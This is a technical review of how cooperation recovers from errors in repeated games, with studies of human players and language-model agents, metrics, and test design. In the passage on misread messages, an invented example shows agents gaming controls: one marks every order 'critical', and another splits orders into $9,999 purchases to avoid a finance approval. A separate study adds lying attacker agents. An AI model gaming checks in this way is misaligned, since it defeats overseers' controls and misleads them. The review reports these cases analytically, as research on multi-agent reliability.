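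Cooperation is easier to stabilise when the players' signals are not independent. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) describe a case with public signals that are identical when the players act alike and drawn independently when they don't. Players can then cooperate until the signals differ, and punish only when they do. Heller also notes that cooperation can be stable if players can report their private signals to each other.

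### What people do under each kind of monitoring

The theory suggests that people should find private monitoring very difficult. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this with 206 players at New York University, about 70 for each kind of monitoring. In the two imperfect kinds, one signal in ten was wrong. After each round there was a 90 per cent chance of another, and players changed partners after each game.

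The results below come from the last four games of each session, except for the estimated strategies and the rates by previous round.

| | Perfect | Public | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperation in round 1 | 65% | 73% | 61% |
| Cooperation in all rounds | 46% | 58% | 46% |
| Cooperation after cooperating and seeing cooperation | 95% | 92% | 92% |
| After cooperating and seeing defection | 41% | 55% | 47% |
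| After defecting and seeing cooperation | 22% | 47% | 35% |
| After defecting and seeing defection | 11% | 14% | 11% |
| Estimated share of lenient strategies | 33% | 48% | 51% |
| Estimated share of forgiving strategies | 46% | 53% | 45% |

Players with private signals cooperated as often as players who saw every move correctly. They made the same move as their partner 66 per cent of the time, compared with 71 to 72 per cent under the other two kinds of monitoring. The 66 per cent rate was about 12 percentage points higher than independent choices would have produced, so these players kept their play roughly aligned without a shared record.

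Players did not randomise as a belief-free equilibrium requires. In the version of that equilibrium that looks back only one round, the gap between cooperation rates after a good signal and after a bad one should be 29 percentage points under perfect monitoring and 37 under noisy monitoring, whether public or private. The actual gap was largest under perfect monitoring, at 35 points, compared with 25 under public and 30 under private.

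An estimated 20 per cent of players with private signals instead kept a running tally, a strategy called Sum2, compared with none under perfect monitoring. A Sum2 player starts a counter at zero, adds 1 for each good signal up to a maximum of 2, subtracts 1 for each bad signal down to a minimum of −2, and cooperates unless the counter is negative. Once the counter reaches 2, the player defects only after at least three bad signals, so a single misreading does not trigger defection. Another 10 per cent waited for three consecutive bad signals and then defected for ever.

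Under private monitoring, people thus waited longer before punishing, but they were apparently no more willing to stop once they had started. The estimated share of unforgiving strategies was 20 per cent under private monitoring and 6 per cent under public monitoring, although the difference was not statistically significant. In the 2019 version of the study, Aoyagi and colleagues stress that strategies were more lenient and complex under both kinds of imperfect monitoring than under perfect monitoring.

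### Turning private records into a public one

Recent theory suggests that sharing information can make a breakdown permanent, even though it should help if diverging records cause the trouble. *Peace Talk and Conflict Traps* (Gyarmathy and Lukyanov, 2025) models two groups whose members meet once in each period. Each member enters its second meeting remembering only whether its first opponent seemed to choose conflict, and that memory is wrong with probability ε. Unlike in the prisoner's dilemma, a member of a normal group prefers peace if it expects peace. The older of the two members in a meeting can first give up some payoff to send the other a private reassurance.

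Members of normal groups sometimes accept a lower payoff to give the reassurance when their memory is alarming, but never when it is benign. This makes conflict less likely to start but does not shorten it, because once two normal groups are in conflict, it ends only when someone misperceives an attack as peace. At a 5 per cent misperception rate, that takes 20 periods on average.

Gyarmathy and Lukyanov then let some reassurances leak to the public. From then on, a leaked success can make everyone expect peace, and a leaked failure can make everyone expect conflict. Under some settings, either can happen. The model replaces the people in every period, so its results do not carry over directly to one pair of agents. It does show that a shared record can make the expectations created by its first entries permanent.

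In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents build a shared record through gossip. In the main game, one agent decides whether to give up some of its own payoff so that another gains more than the donor loses, and the same two never meet again. The recipient then broadcasts a message about the donor to the whole group, in one of five tones from praise to harsh criticism. The record is public, but its messages can be biased or false.

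Without gossip, only the two agents involved knew what the donor had done, and six of the eight models never cooperated. GPT-4o Mini cooperated 36 per cent of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite 8 per cent. Defection is the only equilibrium without gossip, because partners never meet again to reward or punish each other. With gossip, cooperation ranged from 60 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to 100 per cent for DeepSeek V3.1 in its reasoning mode. Each model was run only five times, and the results of the three least cooperative models varied widely between runs.

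Zhu and colleagues also added two attackers who always defected, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the honest agents still earned more than the attackers, partly because they compared accusations with their own experience. When a single positive or negative signal replaced the written messages, cooperation fell sharply unless the agents had been told what the signal meant. Some models did worse even when they had been told.

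This is encouraging evidence that models can use an unreliable public record, but weak evidence about recovery. The figures for the attack compare average earnings, which do not show whether a falsely accused agent regained its partners' cooperation. Each agent also made only four donation decisions per game, which leaves little time for a reputation to fall and recover.

### What a test has to log

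When an agent privately misreads a move, a tester who has only a log of executed moves will blame the wrong agent. In the example with A and B, the log shows mutual cooperation in round 3 and an unprovoked defection by A in round 4. The tester would conclude that A defects first and B retaliates, although A was responding to what it saw. The fuller log described earlier prevents this mistake because it includes the move each player observed. It should also contain any notes or summary that an agent wrote itself. In a separate set of runs, the tester can ask each player privately "Who defected first?" and "What does the other player think you did last round?"

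The tester should then use each player's own record to judge leniency and forgiveness, and the moves actually played to judge recovery. The divergence itself can be measured by the first round in which the records differ, the share of entries that differ, and the number of defections that were justified in the defector's record but not in the partner's. If there are many such defections, both sides think they are punishing the other.

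To keep the points from revealing a misreading, the software can base each player's points on its own move and the signal it receives about the other's move, as Aoyagi and colleagues did. At a 5 per cent misreading rate, a cooperator should receive 57 points after a signal of cooperation and −3 after a signal of defection, and a defector should receive 94 and 14 respectively. The expected payoffs are then 18 times the usual prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0.

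To test whether differing histories prevent recovery, a tester can replay the same saved errors in three arms. In the first, each player sees the true moves. In the second, both players see both signals, and in the third, each sees only its own signal. All three keep the random payoffs. A fourth arm can start like the third, then show both players the two complete records after round 12. If cooperation returns only after that, the models were willing to cooperate but lacked the information. If it does not return, correcting the record was not enough.

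## Misread messages, apologies and compensation

Two agents whose records differ could resolve the difference by writing to each other. But agents write in ordinary language, which can be misread, so a message can cause a breakdown in cooperation as well as repair one.

### How a message becomes a noisy signal

In *Prospective Interpretation Risk*, Yang, Deen and colleagues (2026) divide a handoff between two models into steps. The sender writes a message to convey an intended task, and the receiver infers the task from the message and then acts. An interpretation failure occurs when the receiver infers a task that the sender did not intend. Better wording can prevent this, but it cannot help when the receiver understands the task and does it badly.

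In a repeated game, an agent that receives a message often has to work out whether the sender is cooperating. If it gets this wrong, it has made a perception error, even if it read every word correctly.

One cause of misread messages is ambiguity. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025), in *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, give an invented example in which an agent managing a power grid tells a public relations agent that a substation is "stable", meaning that it is out of danger but cannot yet carry a full load. The other agent takes "stable" to mean repaired and tells residents to use power normally, and the surge in demand causes a second blackout. Reid and colleagues add that a model may make up details that a message leaves out.

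Another cause is a message that is accurate but omits what the reader needs. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (Chu and Shen, 2026) gives an example in which one agent knows which connector a customer ordered and another knows which connector arrived. Each connector is equally likely to be either of two types. If each agent reports only the probability that the two match, both correctly answer 50 per cent, whatever they have seen. If they name the connectors instead, they know at once whether the two match.

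### A delay notice read as a defection

Suppose that supplier B ships 40 crates to customer A every week, and A pays every Wednesday. Shipping in full and paying on time count as cooperation, and both agents play tit-for-tat. In week 3, B's warehouse is closed until Thursday. B writes to A on Tuesday:

> This week's order is on hold until Thursday.

B tells A that the crates are "on hold", meaning that they will leave two days late. In A's instructions, "on hold" means that one side has stopped an order because of a dispute, so A concludes that B is withholding the crates and does not pay.

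| Week | A | B | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Pays (C) | Ships (C) | Both have been cooperating |
| 3 | Withholds payment (D) | Ships late, in full (C) | A misread the notice |
| 4 | Pays (C) | Ships nothing (D) | A responds to the crates, B to the missing payment |
| 5 | Withholds payment (D) | Ships (C) | Each copies the other's last move |

A learns of its mistake when the crates arrive, but by then it has actually defected. From week 4 the two take turns defecting, just as they would after an accidental defection.

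This is easier to repair than a misreading that stays in a private log. If A connects the late crates with the notice, it can tell that its own defection was unprovoked. A contrite player would then accept B's retaliation in week 4, and cooperation would return in week 5. But if A's notes still contain "B withheld the week 3 order", each agent will think the other started it.

B could have written a clearer notice:

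> All 40 crates are ready and will leave on Thursday, when the warehouse reopens. We have no dispute with you.

Even then A might have reason to doubt it, because a supplier deliberately holding back crates could write the same thing. In another invented case from Reid and colleagues, a cash-flow agent deliberately delays purchase orders to improve its figures. An inventory agent responds by marking every order "critical". The cash-flow agent then demands the finance chief's approval for orders above $10,000, and the inventory agent splits its orders into purchases of $9,999. An agent that is suspicious of a delay notice is therefore sometimes right.

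### How often models misread each other

In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) studied groups of typically three to seven models that debated questions in fields such as medicine, finance and programming. Of 7,300 runs, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer, and 3,211 of those lasted more than one round. A language model labelled the errors in these 3,211 runs, often giving one run several labels.

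| Label | Failed runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Group fails to correct a mistake | 3,046 | 95% |
| Group agrees or decides in a flawed way | 2,677 | 83% |
| Any communication failure | 456 | 14% |
| Agents interpret the task or its terms differently | 98 | 3% |
| Agents do not pass on relevant information | 29 | 1% |

The last two rows are types of communication failure. Groups corrected mismatched interpretations more easily than most other errors. "Failing to correct a mistake" means the group kept a wrong answer, so the 95 per cent figure does not measure recovery of cooperation.

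These counts do not show that communication failures caused the wrong answers. Pitre and colleagues also labelled 500 successful debates and found communication errors in 34.6 per cent of them, compared with 18.4 per cent of failed debates on a matching mix of questions. They think the rate was higher mostly because labelling with the prompt for successful debates included minor weaknesses that labelling with the prompt for failed debates left out.

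To measure misreading, Yang and colleagues sent the same 6,629 questions to five open-weight models and asked which task each question set, with the intended task, a similar task and "neither" as the options. They asked six times, varying the wording and the order of the options. Misreading rates ranged from 1.7 per cent for Qwen3.6 to 10.7 per cent for Nemotron-3 Nano. Much of that gap came from the test's design, because Nemotron did badly when the intended task was listed last. When it was listed first or second, the worst model still misread 3.8 times as often as the best.

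A tester who checks only the final result will miss some misreadings. In 32 per cent of cases where a model misread the question, its answer still passed the check.

Misreadings can also add up when agents pass a message along a chain, a risk that Reid and colleagues describe but do not measure. The average misreading rate in Yang and colleagues' test was about 4.5 per cent. If five agents in a chain each misread independently at that rate, the chance of at least one misreading is 21 per cent. The chance is 8 per cent at the best readers' rate and 43 per cent at the worst readers' rate.

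Misreadings may not be independent when two agents exchange similar messages every week. Yang and colleagues ran the models at temperature zero, and five repeats gave almost identical misreading rates. A model that misreads a particular notice once will therefore probably misread it again. If the misreading rate is 5 per cent and errors are independent, about 40 per cent of ten-round games contain a misreading, usually just one. If B instead sends the same notice every round and A always reads it the same way, 5 per cent of games contain ten misreadings and the rest contain none. Generous tit-for-tat can recover from a single misreading, but not from one that recurs every round.

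The most effective remedy in that study was to have a model rewrite the messages after learning which features tend to cause misreadings. This cut the misreading rate from 4.16 to 2.31 per cent. Nearly all the rewrites kept the original question and added a line stating what kind of answer the sender wanted. Telling the sender which model would read the message made almost no further difference.

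Chu and Shen tested what agents lose by sending too little. In one task, two agents judged whether a product met an order's requirements. They were right in 44 of 60 cases when they exchanged probabilities, and in all 60 when the final reader received the specifications. In another task, one agent held a table of yes-or-no decisions and the other knew which entry mattered. Two Qwen models had 64 tokens for messages. They answered 74 of 100 cases correctly when the table holder sent whatever fitted, and all 100 when the other agent first asked for the entry it needed.

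Customer A should probably ask what "on hold" means before it withholds payment. But some models don't ask reliably. A Gemma model left out the request in 32 of 50 exchanges. Even complete information is not always enough. When the larger Qwen model received a full table of 1,024 entries in compressed form, it answered 22 of 25 cases correctly, and it needed a larger reasoning allowance to get all 25 right.

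### Why these rates do not carry over to a dilemma

The agents in all these experiments were working on joint tasks or answering questions, so the sender had no reason to mislead and the receiver had no reason to suspect it. A misreading could lead to a wrong answer, but no agent gained from it or retaliated. The rates therefore cannot serve as the error rate ε in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, and they do not show how often a misreading starts a lasting conflict. In a dilemma, a suspicious reader may assume the worst about an ambiguous notice.

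A tester can measure how much suspicion changes a model's reading of a message before running any games. The tester writes about fifty notices for which the sender's conduct is known. Each model labels the sender as cooperating, defecting or impossible to judge, with the options in random order. In a second run, the prompt adds that the same sender defected two rounds earlier. The difference between the two runs shows the effect of suspicion.

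### When people can state their intentions

Game theorists call a message "cheap talk" if it costs nothing to send and does not bind the sender. Arechar and colleagues let people in a noisy repeated game tell their partner which move they intended. Most messages were honest, although most players lied at least occasionally. The messages raised cooperation when the payoff from cooperating was high but reduced overall cooperation when the payoff was lower. Arechar and colleagues conclude that cheap talk helps only when players already have a selfish reason to cooperate.

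By contrast, verified intentions raised cooperation in both cases in the experiment by Rand and colleagues. The difference is probably because a player who defects on purpose can falsely claim it was an accident, and has more reason to do so when honest cooperation earns little. A test of messages between models should therefore use at least two sets of payoffs.

### Free apologies between language models

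Ufeoshi and colleagues tested whether cooperation follows when language models apologise. They paired Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Mistral Large 3 each with a copy of itself. As in the elicitation method of Pal and colleagues, the prompt specified what both copies had just done.

1. Each copy decided whether to apologise. If it did, it wrote a message of up to 30 words. It also chose a reason for its decision from a list, such as remorse or repairing trust.
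2. Each copy saw the other's decision, message and reason.
3. Each copy chose its next move, and the trial ended.

The payoffs were penalties, with 0 for a lone defector and 10 for its partner. Two cooperators received 2 each, or 5 in a "harsh" version, and two defectors received 6 or 8. Most of the experiment's 8,160 trials also described an earlier round and who had apologised after it.

The models differed in what they apologised for. GPT-5.5 and Gemini almost always apologised after defecting and rarely did so otherwise. In trials with an earlier round, Claude apologised only 14 percentage points more often after exploiting its partner than after being exploited, compared with 95 points for GPT-5.5 and 97 for Gemini. In trials without an earlier round, Mistral apologised every time it was exploited, so an apology from Mistral is poor evidence that it did anything wrong.

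The next table shows how often each copy cooperated after the first copy had apologised.

| Model | After a one-sided defection: defector | After a one-sided defection: partner | After mutual defection: apologiser | After mutual defection: partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% | 79% | 87% |
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% | 99% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% | 49% | 50% |

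GPT-5.5 and Gemini repaired mutual defection almost every time, but they had more trouble repairing the one-sided defection that an accident creates. Repair then requires the partner to accept a 10-point penalty without retaliating. About a third of GPT-5.5's partners and more than half of Gemini's retaliated despite the apology.

After a one-sided defection, Claude cooperated 73 per cent of the time when it apologised and 41 per cent when it didn't. This difference does not show that apologies work, because the models chose when to apologise, and Claude may have apologised mainly when it was going to cooperate anyway. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologised so consistently after defecting that their behaviour with and without an apology can't be compared. After mutual defection, Mistral cooperated less often when it apologised (49 per cent) than when it didn't (94 per cent).

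The stated reasons did not help much either. In trials with an earlier round, when a defector chose "repair trust" as its reason, mutual cooperation followed about 74 per cent of the time for Claude and 23 per cent for Mistral.

Some of Claude's apologies recommended Option A, the defection, as a way to cooperate. After one round of mutual cooperation it wrote, "Let's try cooperating with mutual OptionA next round". In the second experiment, Claude apologised 13 times after rounds in which it had cooperated, and both copies then defected every time. It may have misread the payoffs and passed the mistake on to its partner in its messages.

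The harsh version also makes defections harder to interpret. Two players who take turns exploiting each other receive an average penalty of 5, the same as two steady cooperators. This violates the usual condition that steady cooperation is better than taking turns, so a copy that defects after being exploited may be proposing to take turns, which is equally good.

### Apologies with compensation

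An apology alone lets the defector keep everything it gained. In a second experiment with 480 trials, Ufeoshi and colleagues let an apologising copy take on some of its partner's penalty. The table covers one-sided defections, with 30 trials per model.

| Model | Trials with compensation | Average transfer | Mutual cooperation after compensation | Mutual cooperation after an apology alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
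| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 29 of 29 | Only one such trial |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 8 of 8 | 4 of 22 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 1 of 30 | No such trials |

Gemini's results are the best evidence that compensation helps. Its defectors cooperated in all 30 trials, so the difference in cooperation came from their partners, who cooperated every time they received compensation and 4 times out of 22 when they did not. This gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. However, Gemini chose when to compensate, and the accompanying messages may have differed in other ways. Claude's results point in the opposite direction.

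Compensation rarely restored cooperation between Mistral copies. The defector paid every time and then cooperated in 18 of 30 trials, but its partner cooperated in only one. Across trials with either copy as the victim, the exploited copy defected next in 59 of 60 cases for Mistral, 39 for Gemini, 28 for Claude and 2 for GPT-5.5.

After mutual defection, only Mistral offered compensation. It did so in all 30 trials, transferring 2 points on average, and 21 of those trials ended in mutual defection again. Compensation makes less sense in this case, because neither side exploited the other and equal transfers in both directions cancel out.

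How much compensation a defector should give depends on how much it gained. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an agent gains 2 points by defecting against a cooperator, so a transfer of 2 removes the benefit of deliberate defection even if the partner always forgives. A transfer of 2.5 splits the round's 5 points equally, and a transfer of 3 leaves the partner no worse off than if both had cooperated. In Ufeoshi and colleagues' two milder versions, the gain was also 2, which is less than every model's average transfer. In the harsh version it was 5, so a typical transfer from Claude, GPT-5.5 or Mistral would still have left a deliberate defector better off.

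The payments were also hypothetical, because they changed the penalties from a round invented in the prompt, and the trial ended after the next move. In a longer game, a payment would reduce the defector's final score.

### Testing repair messages

In all these trials, both copies saw the same account of who had defected. After a private misreading, each agent may blame the other. Models like GPT-5.5 and Gemini rarely apologise unless they have defected, so in that case they might not apologise at all. In the delivery example, an apology is likely only if A realises that it misread the notice. A could then add compensation to its late payment.

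To find out whether messages cause repair, the tester has to control which messages the model receives. A scripted partner can defect in round 6 and cooperate in every other round. After the defection, the software randomly sends the model no message, a fixed apology, or the same apology with a transfer of 2.5 points that counts towards both final scores. The model then plays on for several rounds. Because the choice is random, any consistent difference in the model's later moves across the three conditions is an effect of what the software sent.

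The test also needs a partner that abuses apologies by defecting every second round and apologising each time. This partner exploits a model that always accepts apologies without compensation, just as it exploits tit-for-two-tats. If the partner also transfers 2.5 points to the model after each defection, the partner and the model each average 2.75 points a round, and the partner would score higher by always cooperating.

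## Measuring recovery and choosing the length of runs

A pair of agents can look good on one measure of recovery and bad on another, even when both are calculated from the same noisy games. The choice of measure also affects how many games a test needs, since a game with no error, or one that ends right after an error, provides almost no information about recovery.

### Six measures on one record

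The record below is invented. In round 6 the software changed B's cooperation to a defection, and it left every other move as the player chose it. Each cell gives A's move, then B's.

| Rounds | 1–5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10–12 | 13 | 14 | 15–20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moves | CC | CD | DC | DD | CD | CC | DC | CD | CC |

A punishes B for two rounds, then offers cooperation in round 9, and B reciprocates in round 10. In round 13 A defects without provocation. B retaliates once, and both then cooperate to the end.

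| Measure | Formula | Value for this record |
|---|---|---|
| Leniency rate | Cooperative moves right after a partner's first defection, divided by all moves in that position | 0 of 1 |
| Forgiveness rate | Cooperative moves right after the player's own defection, once the partner has defected against its cooperation, divided by all moves in that position | 4 of 6 |
| Recovery time, N(k) | Rounds from the error until both players have cooperated k times in a row | 4 for k = 1, 6 for k = 3, 13 for k = 5 |
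| Recovery share | Games with N(k) of at most W, divided by games in which at least W rounds follow the error | With k = 3: 0 of 1 for W = 5, 1 of 1 for W = 10 |
| Relapse rate | Recovered pairs that break down again within W rounds without a new error, divided by recovered pairs observed for W rounds | 1 of 1 for W = 5 |
| Payoff lost | Points of a pair that always intends to cooperate, under the same errors, minus the pair's own points | 119 − 111 = 8 |

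The **leniency rate** uses at most one decision from each pair in each game. It also gives a perfect score both to an unconditional cooperator and to a patient player who would punish a second defection.

The **forgiveness rate**, which follows Fudenberg and colleagues' definition, ignores what the partner is doing at the time. B counts as unforgiving in round 9, although A had just defected again. A counts as forgiving in round 14, although A started that exchange and had nothing to forgive. *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024), a study of Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5, avoids part of this problem with a measure that penalises continued defection only when the opponent has already returned to cooperation.

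Recovery time depends on k. With k = 1, a single round of mutual cooperation counts as recovery, even if an error caused it. With k = 5, the pair in the record doesn't recover until round 19, because the defection in round 13 interrupts the count. A value of 3 is a reasonable compromise, but the tester should choose k before looking at the results.

The **recovery share** is easy to compare between models, but it counts a pair that recovers at once the same as one that recovers just before the deadline. The **relapse rate** is based on fewer games because it covers only pairs that have recovered. It also needs to be compared with the noiseless arm.

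**Payoff lost** can hide exploitation when it is totalled over the pair. A lone defection lowers the pair's total by only 1 point, while mutual defection lowers it by 4. A pair in which B exploits A forever therefore seems to do much better than a pair in which both defect, although neither pair has recovered. Reporting each player's loss separately makes the exploitation visible. In the record, A and B each lost 4 points.

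### Why the average cooperation rate misleads

The players in the record cooperated in 33 of their 40 moves, or 82.5 per cent. Suppose another pair cooperates until B slips in round 17, and both then defect in rounds 18 to 20. That pair also cooperates in 33 of 40 moves, but it never recovers. The average cooperation rate depends on when the error happened as well as on how the players responded.

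Scheduling the error in the same round of every game removes that difference, but the average cooperation rate after the error still doesn't show how many pairs recovered. Two tit-for-tat players never recover. They alternate between cooperating and defecting, so they cooperate half the time. A model could reach the same 50 per cent if half of its pairs resumed cooperation at once and the other half defected for ever.

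In the Harvard experiment, people cooperated about as often with an error rate of 1/16 as without errors, but they were far more lenient, a difference that average cooperation doesn't show. Many studies of language models still use average cooperation as their main result, including *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, which ran 30 ten-round games per condition.

### Predicting recovery time from four probabilities

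A tester can estimate a player's four memory-one probabilities by counting. For each outcome of the previous round, the tester divides the number of times the player cooperated next by the number of times that outcome occurred. The outcome should be based on the moves actually played, but the next move should be the one the player intended, even if noise changed it.

| Previous round, own move first | CC | CD | DC | DD |
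|---|---|---|---|---|
| A cooperates next | 12 of 13 | 2 of 3 | 1 of 2 | 1 of 1 |
| B cooperates next | 13 of 13 | 0 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 0 of 1 |

B's counts match tit-for-tat exactly. The evidence accumulates unevenly, since 13 of each player's 19 decisions follow mutual cooperation and only one follows mutual defection.

Using fewer categories loses information. The grudge-holder label Affonso uses, for instance, depends only on the opponent's last move. A model gets it by cooperating more than 60 per cent of the time after the opponent cooperates and less than 3 per cent after the opponent defects. B would qualify, having cooperated after 16 of 16 cooperations and 0 of 3 defections, although its play matches tit-for-tat. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating cooperation separately after the player's own cooperation and after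 its own defection.

To predict recovery, the tester multiplies the two players' probabilities. If B exploited A in the last round, A cooperates with its CD probability and B with its DC probability, so the chance that both cooperate is the product of the two. Nowak's table of all sixteen such products gives the chance of moving from any outcome to any other.

For two copies of one model, let h₁ be the expected number of rounds until mutual cooperation after a one-sided defection, and h₂ the same number after mutual defection. Then

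h₁ = 1 + a₁h₁ + b₁h₂

h₂ = 1 + a₂h₁ + b₂h₂

where a is the chance that the next round is again one-sided and b the chance that both defect. The subscripts give the starting point, as for h. For generous tit-for-tat with a forgiveness probability of one third, a₁ is 2/3 and b₁ is 0, so h₁ is 3, the value found earlier by following the retaliations one by one.

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models: Evidence from Evolutionary Game Theory* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) reports these probabilities for three older models. The models played each other, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. The last three columns are calculated from the paper's figures for two copies of each model playing each other.

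| Model | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD | Rounds to return after a one-sided defection | Rounds of cooperation between breakdowns | Long-run share of mutual cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 98.7% | 62.6% | 64.7% | 39.7% | 2.8 | 39 | 93% |
| GPT-4o mini | 99.6% | 47.3% | 32.3% | 16.3% | 12 | 125 | 91% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.2% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 15.1% | 49 | 63 | 56% |

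Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-4o mini would end up with almost the same long-run share of mutual cooperation. GPT-4o mini copies reach that share because their cooperation rarely breaks down, but when it does, they take about four times as long as Claude 3 Haiku copies to repair it. If imposed errors became frequent, the gap between the two models' shares would widen. To include errors at a rate ε, the tester replaces each probability p with ε + (1 − 2ε)p.

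Such predictions are sensitive to how often a model cooperates after the rarest outcome. If Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated after mutual defection 20 per cent of the time instead of 15.1, its predicted return time would fall from 49 rounds to 31. Estimating that probability to within 5 points takes about 200 decisions after mutual defection. Some outcomes may never occur. In a tournament where each round had a 75 per cent chance of being the last, GPT-4o mini never defected first. It retaliated five times, but each time the match ended before its next move, so Payne and Alloui-Cros recorded "N/A" for its behaviour after defecting.

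The calculation also assumes that a model responds only to the last round, and in the same way in every run. But some models also respond to earlier rounds, as Pal and colleagues found, and runs can differ. If half of a model's pairs forgive at once and half never do, the pooled probabilities wrongly predict that every pair eventually recovers. A tester can check these assumptions by estimating the probabilities from half of the games and comparing the predicted recovery shares with those observed in the other half.

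### The round of the first defection

*SODE*, a May 2026 study of five small open models, measures how long cooperation lasts by recording τ, the round in which an agent first defects against a given partner (the "first-defection round"). If the agent never defects in a game of H rounds, τ is H + 1, or 11 in the study's ten-round games.

In one experiment, five copies of the same model formed a group, and every pair played one game per episode. To test whether committed cooperators made the others cooperate for longer, the researchers instructed two of the five in some groups to keep cooperating and to treat occasional defections as mistakes. Compared with groups without such cooperators, the first defection came about 0.6 rounds later in reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, and about 1.4 rounds earlier in the other models.

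The measure works best for players who cooperate for a while and then stop for good, as people often do when they know the game is ending. The study acknowledges that language models may switch back and forth or defect early at random, which makes τ harder to interpret. For example, with the cooperators present, Llama 3.1 8B's cooperation rate fell by about 11 percentage points, but its average first-defection round hardly changed.

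τ does not measure recovery, because a pair that makes up in the next round has the same value as one that never does. In games with imposed errors, it can also register accidents. A player who always means to cooperate, but whose moves go wrong 5 per cent of the time, has an average τ of 8.6 in a ten-round game instead of 11. A tester who uses τ should therefore calculate it from intended moves.

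*SODE* also reports how much less often a model cooperates after being exploited than after mutual cooperation. The drop was 93 percentage points for Qwen3 8B, while Llama 3.1 8B cooperated 28 points more often after being exploited. A drop near zero suggests that a model is easy to exploit, but a large drop doesn't show how the model recovers from errors. Tit-for-tat, grim trigger and win-stay, lose-shift all have a drop of 100 points and recover very differently.

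### Games that end before recovery

When a game ends before a pair has recovered, the tester knows only that recovery would have taken more rounds than were left. Statisticians call such an observation **right-censored**.

Leaving out runs in which an agent never recovers makes recovery look faster than it is. *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (2026) simulated agents whose partner betrayed them for 40 rounds and then behaved well for 80. It reported the average time agents took to return to that partner, but included only the runs in which they did return, which were 16 to 20 of the 20 runs for each type of agent. The slowest type took 14.5 rounds on average. If agents of that type never returned in four of their runs, counting each of those runs as 80 rounds would raise the average to 27.6.

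Medical researchers use survival analysis when some patients are still alive at the end of a study. It keeps those patients in the data as censored cases, meaning that the event had not happened when observation stopped. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs of up to 20 steps. At each step an agent could wait for a larger reward or take a smaller one and end the run. About one run in six ended early, and the researchers treated the rest as censored at step 20. More than a third of the early endings came at the first step, which a final success rate would not have shown.

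The same method works for recovery. Suppose ten games each contain one error. Four pairs recover, completing three rounds of mutual cooperation 4, 4, 5 and 7 rounds after the error. The other six games end without recovery 3, 5, 6, 8, 10 and 10 rounds after the error. Each time a pair recovers, the tester updates the estimated share of pairs that have not recovered, using only the games that were still running and had not yet recovered. This gives a Kaplan–Meier estimate.

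| Rounds after the error | Games still running, not yet recovered | Recoveries | Share not recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 9 | 2 | 7/9 = 78% |
| 5 | 7 | 1 | 78% × 6/7 = 67% |
| 7 | 4 | 1 | 67% × 3/4 = 50% |

An estimated 50 per cent of games recover within seven rounds. Dividing the four recoveries by all ten games would give 40 per cent, because that counts the game that ended after three rounds as a failure to recover.

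The four pairs that recovered took 5 rounds on average. Adding up the share of pairs not yet recovered in each of the first ten rounds gives 7.6, the average number of those rounds a pair spends before recovering, with pairs that don't recover counted for all ten. This is the restricted mean survival time, which Bogdanov and colleagues report for their own runs. It depends on the chosen limit, ten rounds here, so only figures with the same limit are comparable. The average τ in *SODE* is a similar measure, because *SODE* sets τ to 11 for a game without a defection, which counts the game as having lasted to the limit.

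*Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) uses Greenwood's formula to calculate confidence intervals for such estimates. For the ten games above, the 95 per cent interval around the 50 per cent estimate runs from 13 to 87 per cent, so ten games are far too few for a precise estimate.

Bogdanov and colleagues also estimated the hazard, which here would be the chance that a pair recovers in a given round if it has not already done so. Two generous players have a constant hazard of one in three until they recover. A hazard that starts high and then drops to almost zero suggests a mixture of pairs that forgive quickly and pairs that never do.

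These methods assume that when a game ends is unrelated to how close the pair was to recovering. The assumption holds if the tester draws the lengths in advance, but it fails if, for example, the software voids games after invalid replies and a model gives more invalid replies when it is in conflict with its partner.

### How many games a test needs

Estimating a share p to within d on either side, with 95 per cent confidence, takes about

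n = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/d²

independent cases. For a recovery share near 30 per cent and a margin of 10 percentage points, that is 3.84 × 0.21/0.01, or 81 cases. The worst case, a share of 50 per cent, takes 97. With 30 games per condition, a measured share of 30 per cent has a margin of about 16 points.

Scheduling one error in each of 81 games gives 81 cases in which to measure recovery, whereas random errors leave many games without one. If each of two players has a 5 per cent chance of error per round, 9.75 per cent of rounds contain an error, and the first comes in about round 10 on average. In a ten-round game, measuring recovery over the five rounds after the first error requires that error to fall in rounds 1 to 5, which happens 40 per cent of the time.

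| Design | Games with a usable first error | Games needed | Total rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 rounds, random errors | 40% | 202 | 2,020 |
| 20 rounds, random errors | 79% | 104 | 2,080 |
| 50 rounds, random errors | 99% | 82 | 4,100 |
| 11 rounds, scheduled error in round 6 | 100% | 81 | 891 |

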